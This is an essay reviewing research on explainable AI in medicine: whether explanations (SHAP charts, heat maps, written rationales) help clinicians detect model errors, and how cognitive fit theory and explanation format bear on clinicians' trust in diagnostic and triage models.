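An explanation can expose a wrong input. Suppose a nurse types a pulse of 140 instead of 104, and the attribution list shows pulse at the top, adding 15 percentage points to the predicted risk. She may notice the error and correct it. A plain display of the inputs might also have revealed it, but the list shows which entry affected the prediction most. An explanation can also show that the model handled a correct value wrongly. If a normal pulse lowered the predicted risk, a nurse who knows that the patient takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, can discount that reduction. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a similar case, in which a clinician distrusts a prediction because the model treated laboratory results that worry her as unremarkable.

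These checks work even when the nurse cannot check the output, because she compares the explanation with facts she can establish now. She learns from them that the score is unreliable, but not whether the patient will deteriorate.

An explanation can also expose an irrelevant cue. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. A radiologist would find this alarming even without knowing the patient's outcome. But the diagnosis may still be correct, in which case rejecting it would be a mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to work out the case herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

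Cues that seem odd can still be relevant. An order for a blood test at three in the morning may predict deterioration well, because the doctor who placed it was worried. Clinicians can also read too much into an explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that they may mistake a correlation in it for a cause.

An explanation can also make the answer easier to check. If a model warns that a drug is damaging a patient's kidneys and shows the two blood results that led to the warning, the doctor does not have to search the chart for them. Nothing in the chart can confirm a prediction that the patient will need intensive care tomorrow. When clinicians cannot check a prediction, they can look only for wrong inputs, overlooked facts and irrelevant cues, and they benefit only if they recognise a problem that the model missed.

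### The argument that explanations must allow verification

Fok and Weld think explanations improve individual decisions mainly, and perhaps only reliably, by making predictions easier to check. In their example, a model predicts that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit, and a person has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or trust the model blindly. If the model draws its path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems are similar, in that a solution takes very long to find but can be checked quickly.

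An explanation can sometimes confirm a prediction but not refute it. A path that crosses a wall shows that the model's route is wrong, but another route may still exist. How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to the recommended exit will not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. They expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help. Clinicians often have to make such comparisons, for example between two treatments, and an explanation that covers only the recommended treatment leaves them to work out the case for the other.

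Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons from earlier papers and ask whether people with explanations did better than both people alone and the model alone. They judge that in 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the model's answer. In 21 of those 24, people with explanations did not beat both benchmarks, and in the other three they did just as well with only the model's answer and its confidence. In the five comparisons where the explanation did allow verification, such as maze solving and trivia questions, people beat both benchmarks every time.

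The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and a reader could dispute some of the labels. Their benchmark is also stricter than asking whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones in each case, since an explanation could help people spot some errors without making them more accurate than the model. Only one of the 29 comparisons, on sepsis treatment, was clearly clinical. It used feature attribution and was one of the failures.

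Fok and Weld drew on maze experiments from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) challenged the belief that explanations never reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so if checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the model's answer without doing either.

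They tested this with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The simulated model was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the model's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the model was wrong, the path always went through a wall. On small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On large mazes (50 × 50), which were hard to solve alone, the path reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised overall accuracy.

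How hard the explanation was to read also mattered. When the model gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong answers than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as with no explanation. A version that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall eliminated overreliance, though only 15 people saw it. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of 1 cent.

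Vasconcelos and colleagues support the argument for verification, but add the condition that people must find the check worth the effort. Their mazes were an ideal case, however, because wrong paths always crossed a wall and right ones never did, so anyone who checked could be certain whether a path was right. In terms of Bayes' rule, explanations looked sound in 100% of right cases and 0% of wrong ones. A risk score for next week has no feature that a clinician could check to be certain it is right, and a clearer display or a larger reward cannot supply one.

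### Unfaithful explanations, and faithful ones that mislead

An explanation cannot reliably reveal a model's mistakes if it misdescribes what the model did. Many attribution methods approximate a complex model, and Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can differ from the model's real behaviour and that noise or deliberate manipulation can distort it. SHAP, for example, estimates what a prediction would be without a given input, and the software commonly does this by substituting values from other patients. This may create combinations that no living patient has, such as a systolic blood pressure lower than the diastolic, and the model's predictions for those combinations become part of the explanation.

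A 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that the heat maps did worse. For one method, Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. A heat map that misses the diseased area may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong area, and a comparison with experts cannot show which. Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident, so its maps carried some information about the model's certainty. A hospital could give radiologists that information more directly by displaying the model's confidence.

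Written rationales have the same problem and are more persuasive. Nothing guarantees that a language model's rationale includes what determined its answer. Suppose a family doctor's referral letter mentions "probable sepsis", and the model recommends urgent treatment because of those two words. Its rationale may cite the patient's temperature and white cell count but leave out the letter. A researcher could discover the omission by deleting the two words, running the model again and checking whether the recommendation changed. A doctor who only reads the rationale can't make that comparison, and if the family doctor guessed wrong, the rationale may look as sound as it would have if the guess had been right. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence, and argue that medicine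 needs faithful ones.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the argument for it afterwards, but a listener can still use the argument to check the answer. A model's rationale might likewise cite a blood result that the model never used, and it would still help the doctor if that result settles the question.

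That argument holds only when the doctor can check the answer. If she can't, she has to look for wrong inputs and irrelevant cues in the explanation, and an unfaithful explanation may omit a cue that affected the prediction or include one that didn't. Faithfulness therefore matters most for predictions about the future, where clinicians are least likely to notice that an explanation is unfaithful.

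Even an accurate explanation of how a model reached its prediction does not by itself show whether the prediction is right. A model can reach a wrong answer for sensible reasons, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". The triage nurse's patient, who is 67 and has low blood pressure and a fast pulse, may be in early shock, or she may always have had low blood pressure and have hurried from the car park. Even if SHAP reported the model's use of those three inputs perfectly, the nurse would see the same list in both cases. Knowing the patient's usual blood pressure would help the nurse, but that is information about the patient, not the model.

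### When explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently and both describe the model correctly, because they measure different things. For example, a simplified model might estimate a 31% risk for anyone with low blood pressure, a fast pulse or both, and 6% for everyone else. For a patient with both, one method removes each input in turn and records how far the prediction falls. Either one alone keeps the risk at 31%, so both inputs score zero. SHAP divides the 25-point increase between the inputs by averaging over both orders of adding them, so each gets 12.5 percentage points.

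Agreement or conflict between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence of whether a prediction is right. The methods describe the same model, so they can agree perfectly even when its prediction is wrong.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about such conflicts. The clinicians looked at two patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate within eight hours. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed three factors as contributing most to the prediction. In the first case, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was first on one method's list and missing from the other's. In the second case, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

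The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". The clinicians judged explanations largely by comparing them with their own reasoning, and 12 of the 14 mentioned agreement with their own thinking as a source of trust. A neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

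Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense. But at the bedside, nobody knows yet whether the prediction is accurate. Every prediction in the exercise was correct, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether the clinicians would have found explanations of wrong predictions less convincing. People's accounts of how they use explanations may also be unreliable. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which the explanations' reported usefulness did not correlate with their influence.

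A clinician who trusts explanations that match her own reasoning will trust the model most when it confirms what she already believes. She will accept wrong outputs that rest on a mistake she shares. She will also tend to reject correct ones when the model has detected something she missed, which is when it could help her most.

Agreement is nonetheless evidence that a prediction is right if her errors and the model's are unrelated. Suppose she answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly on her own and the model answers 80% correctly. With unrelated errors, they are both right in 56 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 6, so the answers they agree on are right about 90% of the time. Now suppose the same misleading entries in the record cause both to make errors, and she is wrong in 16 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong. They are then both right in 66 cases and both wrong in 16. The answers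 they agree on are right about 80% of the time, so her agreement adds almost no evidence that the model is right.

A faithful explanation can help a clinician judge how much weight to give the model's agreement with her. If the model relied on the same low blood pressure reading that had already alarmed her, treating its agreement as further support counts one piece of evidence twice. If she relied on the patient's grey skin, which nobody has recorded, and the model relied on a laboratory trend she had not seen, their agreement is stronger evidence, even though the model's reasons look less like hers. This works only if she makes up her mind before she reads the output. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation first may anchor on it. If the explanation led her to agree, her agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

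### The "false hope" debate

Cinà and colleagues summarise *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) as arguing that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but not judge its prediction for one patient. On this view, users too often cannot decide whether an explanation makes sense in the individual case, and fall back on unsupported intuition. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argued in the same year that reasons constructed after the fact shed little light on a model's logic and give people "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better.

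Cinà and colleagues accept much of this criticism for images. A doctor may recognise a kidney in the region a heat map highlights, but she cannot know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same pixels. But they argue that the criticism is much weaker for health records, where each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether those values make the prediction sensible. She can then weigh the prediction as she would a scan that conflicts with a blood test.

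This reply holds for wrong inputs and overlooked facts, since a clinician can recognise them only if she knows what the inputs mean. It is weaker for the "plausible but wrong" cases. For example, high glucose is a sensible reason to predict diabetic complications both in patients who will develop them and in patients who will not. Cinà and colleagues do not say how often clinicians find the reasons for wrong predictions implausible, and the strength of their reply depends on this.

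Cinà and colleagues consider the objection that users are biased, for example towards believing explanations that confirm their own views. They answer that researchers also misuse p-values, yet nobody abandons significance tests for that reason, and they recommend training. Training could teach clinicians to look for contrary evidence, but it could not help them use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones when the explanations do not differ.

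Other critics want proof that a model works instead of an explanation. The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and that accuracy should come before explanation. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog replied that trust also needs justification and accountability, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig asked for explanations that scientists can test as causal hypotheses. Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation.

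*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical models must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One debate it describes concerns a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable. Defenders of explanation argue from this case that a successful trial of a model gives a hospital less information than a successful drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data, and that hospitals can detect them if developers are open about how they built the model. A doctor can also compare her patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the output. They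 add that a wrong answer can come with a seemingly rational explanation.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle position and proposes minimum standards for explanations that would serve doctors and others with a stake in the model.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on what explanations can reveal across many patients. Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians who see odd explanations should report them, so that developers can check the whole model for faults. If a heat map highlights a metal marker on one X-ray, the radiologist learns little about whether that patient has pneumonia, but if this happens on fifty X-rays, the developer has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the marker.

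## Cognitive fit theory and its tests in clinical decision support

Researchers who study how to show an explanation, once its content has been decided, often start from cognitive fit theory. Iris Vessey published the theory in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results. She argued that the better format depended on what people had to do with the numbers.

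### How format and task work together

Bačić and Henry (2018) set out Vessey's reasoning in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort in the Context of Decision Timeliness*. She divided tasks into spatial and symbolic ones. In a spatial task, people have to look at the data as a whole and see relationships, such as whether sales are rising. In a symbolic task, they have to find a precise value, such as a person's tax bracket. Formats differ in a similar way, with graphs emphasising relationships and tables emphasising separate values.

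To solve a problem, a person forms a mental representation of it, and both the display and the task shape that representation. If the display emphasises the kind of information the task requires, the person can work directly with what is shown. Vessey called this match cognitive fit. TheorizeIt's reference page *Cognitive fit theory* quotes her as writing that it leaves "no need to transform the mental representation". The theory therefore predicts that people work faster and more accurately when the format matches the task.

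Suppose a ward nurse wants to know whether a patient's oxygen saturation is falling, and the last six hourly readings are 97, 96, 96, 94, 93 and 91%. On a line graph, she can see the line fall. In a table, she has to compare each number with the one before it and remember the differences. Later she has to give a 14 kg child paracetamol at 15 mg per kg. A dosing table gives 210 mg in the row for 14 kg. With a graph of dose against weight, she would have to find 14 on one axis, go up to the line and across to the other axis, and she might misread the dose as 200 or 220 mg.

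When the format of information does not match the task, people can convert the information into the form they need, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Or they can change their approach to suit the display, which may also take more effort and can lead them to answer a different question. For example, a nurse checking a table of oxygen saturations for a trend might note only that the latest reading is still above 90% and miss the decline.

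Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory with 128 MBA students. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, which reproduces some of the material, the students used a graph or a table of a year's deposits and withdrawals. Matching the format to the task markedly improved performance on symbolic tasks. Matching the students' skills to the format or the task helped much less.

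### Extensions and mixed findings on effort

Dennis and Carte (1998) later applied the theory to maps, comparing them with tables in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*. People using maps were faster and more accurate when the task depended on which areas bordered each other. On other geographic tasks, they were faster but less accurate.

In *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, Umanath and Vessey (1991) studied prediction, which is closer to what clinicians do with a risk score than looking up information is. Participants predicted bankruptcies from financial data shown as tables, graphs or schematic faces whose features represented the numbers. When participants had more information to take in, they did better with faces than with graphs or tables, and about equally well with graphs and tables.

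Speier, Vessey and Valacich (2003) studied interruptions, which are common in emergency departments. Interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and harmed it on complex ones. Spatial formats reduced these effects, but symbolic formats did not.

Researchers usually attribute such results to the extra effort a mismatch requires, which they say makes people slower and less accurate. Bačić and Henry found that few of the more than 50 papers on the theory had measured effort, and that some had reported results that contradicted it. They therefore asked 68 business students to solve simple and complex problems with financial data, using graphs or tables, and to rate their effort from 1 to 7.

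On simple problems, the format made no significant difference to effort. On complex problems, students reported less effort with graphs than with tables when the problem was spatial (5.19 versus 5.55), and less with tables than with graphs when it was symbolic (4.84 versus 5.22). The evidence for both differences is modest. Bačić and Henry used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.034 and 0.031. The more usual two-tailed tests would have doubled both values, putting them just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

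Students who reported more effort took longer, but effort explained only about 5 to 6% of the variation in time and had no detectable relationship with accuracy. On complex problems, though, students were more accurate when the format matched the task, so fit may have improved their accuracy in some way other than by saving effort. Bačić and Henry also suggest that two effects may have cancelled out, because people who struggle with an unsuitable display make more mistakes, while people who choose to work harder make fewer.

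### What fit could do for trust

Vessey's theory is about how quickly and accurately people use information and does not address trust. In 2018, Bačić and Henry still listed trust among the outcomes that researchers should study next. Clinical researchers have since linked the theory to trust, often by assuming that explanations that are easier to use will earn more of it. A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, gives some support to this assumption. The review found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while those that are confusing, demanding or poorly suited to the task can leave it unchanged or lower it.

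However, an easy-to-read explanation may raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike. Most experiments on cognitive fit measure accuracy on questions that the display can answer. For example, the triage nurse can use a SHAP chart to find out which input raised her patient's risk most, and a well-chosen format will help her see quickly that it was blood pressure, at 12 percentage points. But she also has to decide whether to act on the 31% score, and no chart of the same SHAP values shows whether she should.

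An explanation's format can help a clinician detect an error when the explanation contains some sign of it. For example, a mistyped pulse rate is easier to find in a display that prints the recorded value beside each SHAP score than in one that shows only coloured bars. Cognitive fit may also explain why a highlighted route helped people reject wrong answers more than written directions did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Following a route is a spatial task, and every wrong route visibly crossed a wall.

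Cognitive fit should therefore help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones when they have something to check and the format makes checking easier. If they have nothing to check, a better format can still change their trust, but there is no reason to expect a larger change for right outputs than for wrong ones.

### Whether easier formats earn more trust

Chu, Chen and colleagues' experiment in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) bears directly on the link between ease and trust. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung lesions with help from a simulated conversational model. The doctors had to distinguish conditions that can look alike, such as early lung cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. For each patient, the doctor had up to 90 seconds to read the history, symptoms, test results and imaging findings, then saw the model's diagnosis and an explanation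 before choosing one of three possible diagnoses.

The explanation came in one of four formats. A decision tree branched at each diagnostic criterion, a flowchart showed the steps and causes that led to the conclusion, a table sorted the evidence into categories, and highlighting marked the key evidence in a written account. The researchers also varied the model's reliability by changing how often it suggested a wrong diagnosis. Each doctor saw five patients under each of the eight combinations of format and reliability, for a total of 40 cases. After each set of five, the doctor rated mental workload and, on a five-point scale, trust in the model.

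| Format | Trust | Workload | Seconds per case, high reliability | Seconds per case, low reliability | Diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 7.92 | 87 | 96 | 96.4% |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 6.87 | 79 | 107 | 97.3% |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 8.35 | 99 | 113 | 95.5% |
| Table | 3.02 | 7.34 | 85 | 91 | 96.8% |

Format had a significant effect on trust, workload and time, but not on accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, although Chu and colleagues had predicted that they would trust it least and decision trees most. Its 0.12-point lead over decision trees was significant in their analysis (p = 0.023), but small compared with the standard deviations of the ratings, which were about 0.8 and 1.0. The large difference was between these two formats and tables.

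Doctors did not consistently trust easier formats more. Decision trees had the lowest workload and the second-highest trust, which fits a link between ease and trust reasonably well. But tables had the second-lowest workload and the shortest average time, and doctors trusted them least. Highlighted text demanded more effort than tables but scored more than a point higher on trust. Across the four formats, the rank correlation between ease and trust is exactly zero. Four formats are too few to establish that ease never matters, but these results count against the idea that ease leads directly to trust.

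Familiarity may partly explain this result. At the end, eight doctors preferred highlighted text, five preferred decision trees, three preferred tables, two preferred flowcharts, and four could not choose. Those who preferred highlighted text said it was familiar from other conversational systems and kept the whole diagnostic context, which suited how they normally read clinical material.

Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022), in *Designing for Confidence*, had already tested whether effort affects confidence outside medicine. They based their hypotheses on cognitive fit theory and used a model that named the object in a photograph, such as an elephant. The explanation marked the parts of the photograph that had influenced the model, using a cloud of points, a heat map or an outline. It appeared either on top of the photograph or separately on a black background. Karran and colleagues expected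 people to find the overlay easier, because they would not have to look back and forth to match the marks to the object.

In one of their two studies, 19 people rated their confidence in the model while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The display affected both pupil size and confidence, but the changes in pupil size did not account for the changes in confidence. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest link between effort and confidence.

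Their other study, with 206 online participants, supported one of their predictions and contradicted another. On a seven-point scale, participants were more confident in the model when the explanation was overlaid on the photograph (5.01) than when it appeared separately (4.55). But they were slightly more confident with the cluttered cloud of points (4.85) than with the heat map (4.77) or the clean outline (4.73), although the researchers had expected the outline to do best. Karran and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made the model seem more transparent. If so, people trusted the display more because it appeared to reveal more, whether or not they could use the extra information.

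### Whether format helps trust follow reliability

In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the model's reliability affected doctors' trust more than the format did. Average trust was 4.66 with the more reliable model and 2.72 with the less reliable one, a gap of 1.94 points, compared with 1.15 points between the best and worst formats. The doctors' general trust was therefore appropriately higher when the model was generally more accurate.

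A format that helped doctors respond better to an unreliable model would have widened the gap between the two reliability levels. Chu and colleagues found no significant interaction between format and reliability (F = 0.534), so they have no evidence that any format did this. However, they planned the experiment to detect a medium effect (f = 0.25), and the interaction they observed was smaller (f of about 0.16). With only 22 doctors, they could have missed a modest difference between formats.

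The doctors also seem to have been able to check the models' answers, which users of many decision-support models cannot do. They had the patient's history, test results and imaging findings, and only three diagnoses to choose from. They chose the right diagnosis in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable model and 95.5% with the less reliable one. If the less reliable model was wrong in one case out of five, doctors who always followed it would have been right only 80% of the time. To reach 95.5%, they must have rejected at least three quarters of its wrong suggestions.

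High accuracy in both conditions leaves little room for any format to improve diagnoses, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. It also means that doctors could see that some of the less reliable model's suggestions were wrong, and could lower their trust in it accordingly. If the model had predicted death within 30 days, they would have had no such evidence by the end of a set of five patients, and might have trusted both versions equally.

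The effect of the model's reliability on time depended on the format. When the model was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer per case with decision trees but only 6 seconds longer with tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that some of the added time went into checking the model's advice. A suspicious doctor may go through a decision tree branch by branch, while a table has no sequence to follow. But the extra time did not detectably improve accuracy, and doctors may also have spent it trying to make sense of a tree that led to a wrong conclusion.

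### What clinicians' preferences show about fit

*Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* summarises a study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026), who present their results as support for cognitive fit. They trained a model to predict deterioration that might lead to intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube), using ten medical variables over seven hours from the records of 4,608 critically ill patients. The best version had an AUC of 0.94. The researchers then designed three displays of its SHAP scores over time: a force plot (which shows how inputs raise or lower the prediction), a bar chart and a heat map. They recruited 206 clinicians through the survey platform Prolific to evaluate the displays.

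The clinicians answered factual questions that tested their understanding of the displays. They rated the heat map the most useful and easiest to use, although they found it less clear at first. Xian and colleagues conclude that the heat map suits the way clinicians think about changes over time, and that format shapes trust. However, they compared comprehension and opinions of the displays, and their reported results do not compare right predictions with wrong ones or show whether clinicians made different decisions with different displays.

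The results also offer limited support for cognitive fit itself. Vessey's theory predicts that the best format changes with the task, so a test needs at least two formats and two tasks. For example, a heat map should do well when clinicians judge which variables are getting worse over seven hours, but a table should beat it when they report the exact SHAP score for blood pressure at the third hour. If a study finds one display best for only one task, that display may simply be better designed, rather than a better fit for the task.

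Without a second task, researchers can also easily explain any result as fit after seeing it. Before their experiment, Chu and colleagues expected decision trees to perform best because trees follow the logic of diagnosis. Afterwards, they attributed the success of highlighted text to its match with doctors' reading habits. Both explanations are reasonable, but if cognitive fit theory can explain either result, it did not predict the one they found. To support the theory, researchers would have to define a match in advance and then find that the best format changes with the task.

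Studies of clinicians' preferences also disagree about which format is best. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts compared several ways of presenting SHAP scores from a model that analyses clinical text. They rated charts of symptoms with a short narrative summary the most interpretable, and rated the usual word-by-word bar charts and heat maps lower than every new format. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed clinicians about four kinds of explanation for predictions based on intensive care admission notes. The clinicians responded more positively to written rationales than to highlighted passages, feature attributions or examples of similar patients.

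The heart specialists and other professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP bar charts. They liked the quick overview, and many said the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician said the most important factor on the chart was the one they would have guessed. Another admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and asked for an explanation. People can like a chart because it is quick to read and confirms what they expected, whether or not the prediction is right.

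Early research on cognitive fit offers another reason to be cautious about preferences. The students in Vessey and Galletta's experiment preferred tables to graphs overall, but the researchers concluded that giving managers the displays they wanted would do little to improve their decisions, and advised designers to study the task instead. Many of the clinical studies that invoke fit have nonetheless treated clinicians' preferences as the evidence that a display suits the task.

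### Whether the format or the content makes the difference

An explanation may be more convincing because of what it contains rather than how it looks. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which these two causes are hard to separate. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about hypothetical patients, then saw a model's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. Each participant saw all three versions, with six patients for each.

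The weight of advice, which is 1 when a doctor adopts the recommendation completely, rose with each addition:

| | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The increase was statistically significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows (p = 0.135). The weight nearly doubled among emergency doctors, from 0.43 to 0.83, but rose from 0.48 to 0.58 among doctors in surgical departments, an increase that could be due to chance.

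Trust also rose, with residents' average score on a trust questionnaire going from 25.7 with advice alone to 28.8 with SHAP and 31.0 with the clinical interpretation. Participants also found the system easier to use, although their ratings of its complexity hardly changed. These results are consistent with cognitive fit, since doctors may find reasons in clinical language easier to use than SHAP scores. But the clinical interpretation also added content, so participants may have moved towards the advice because they had read a better argument for it. The study's design cannot separate that effect from the effect of the format.

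The published averages show that the explanations made the model more influential, but not whether the doctors were right to change their decisions. The averages do not separate good recommendations from bad ones, and the study's abstract and supplementary tables do not mention any wrong advice.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effect of an explanation's format from that of its content. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer for family doctors. In earlier research they cite, doctors who saw its estimate changed how inclined they were to refer a patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. In a later study, adding a chart of the factors behind each estimate did not increase doctors' trust in the algorithm or their use of it. Rago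 and colleagues wanted to know whether a different explanation would work better.

One study compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which replaces one patient characteristic at a time with a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP scores were shown as a chart, and Occlusion-1 scores as either a chart or a list of sentences. Comparing the two charts tested the effect of content, and comparing the Occlusion-1 chart with the sentences tested the effect of format. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each saw SHAP charts and one of the two Occlusion-1 versions, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

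Members of the public trusted the Occlusion-1 sentences more than the SHAP chart, by 0.46 points (p = 0.009). Medical students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, by 0.57 points (p = 0.035), but showed no significant preference for the sentences over the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, but their results for trust do not support this well. The students' clearest difference was between two charts with different content, and neither group's trust differed significantly between Occlusion-1 as a chart and as sentences. However, that last comparison was between separate groups of participants, which made a difference harder to detect.

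Participants understood much less than they thought. Rago and colleagues asked them to choose which of four descriptions correctly explained what the percentages meant, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The medical students' results correspond to about 39% correct answers for Occlusion-1 and 24% for SHAP, yet they rated their own understanding between 6.2 and 6.8 out of 10.

In one example that is easy to misread, the Occlusion-1 explanation for a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9% attributed an increase of about 31 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 29 to age, 22 to indigestion, 18 to heavy smoking and 11 to loss of appetite. These add up to 111 points, far more than her total risk, because removing almost any one of the factors would remove most of the risk. A reader who took the figures as shares of the 31.9% would be wrong, whether they were shown as bars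 or sentences, and a familiar format can give readers confidence in figures they have misunderstood.

### Which designs could have detected calibration

The studies differ in whether their outputs varied in correctness and in what participants had to provide. These differences affect what each study could have shown about calibration.

| Study | Did the outputs vary in correctness? | What participants provided | What the design could detect |
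|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Yes, at two levels of reliability | Trust after each set of five cases, and a diagnosis in every case | Overall calibration from the ratings, and discrimination from the diagnoses |
| Karran and colleagues, online study | Yes, about 22% were wrong | Confidence after every picture | Discrimination, for outputs that people could check |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Not reported | Decisions before and after advice | Discrimination, if some of the advice was bad |
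| Rago and colleagues | No | Trust in the explanation | Neither |
| Xian and colleagues | No comparison reported | Comprehension and ratings of the displays | Neither |

Chu and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, but they recorded every diagnosis, so they could also calculate how often doctors accepted right and wrong suggestions with each format. However, if one suggestion in five was wrong in the low-reliability condition and none were wrong in the other, each format would have produced just 22 wrong suggestions, one for each doctor. With so few cases, only a very large difference between formats would show up reliably.

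Karran and colleagues had far more data, with about 1,260 right and 350 wrong classifications for each of their six displays. Participants' average confidence that the model would get the next picture right was 5.27 after a right classification and 4.29 after a wrong one. The researchers controlled for correctness when they compared the displays, but did not report whether any display widened this gap, which the interaction test requires. Participants could also see for themselves whether a picture showed an elephant, so a display that widened the gap would have made them respond more strongly to errors they could already see.

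Rago and colleagues used fictitious patients, so a woman with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9% has no real outcome to compare with the prediction. Better measures of trust would not remove this limitation. A study of uncheckable outputs needs real cases whose outcomes the researchers know and the participants do not. Researchers could take these from old hospital records, choose some predictions that turned out right and some that turned out wrong, and show each one in different formats to different clinicians.

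## Explanation format and trust in triage tools

Clinicians doing triage have little chance to check a model's output before they act on it. Researchers have tested explanations of triage advice in several experiments, mostly with old patient records. A Swedish group has run a trial of a triage model with patients waiting for an ambulance.

### Why triage is a hard case

Triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to gather a patient's information and assign a category, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026). Reading an explanation uses some of that time.

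A triage nurse also works with incomplete information. A nurse at the front desk usually has no blood results or scans yet, and a nurse on the telephone cannot see the patient. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* (2026) describes interviews with Swedish primary care nurses about triage by text message. The nurses had lost what the article calls the "clinical ear", the ability to judge urgency from a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. A model that works from the same text also lacks those cues, so its explanation cannot include them.

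Clinicians learn the outcomes of triage decisions late or never. When a hospital has too few intensive care beds, triage also means choosing who gets one, and nobody learns whether a patient who was turned away would have survived in intensive care. Similarly, nobody learns whether the patient who was not offered ECMO would have survived with it.

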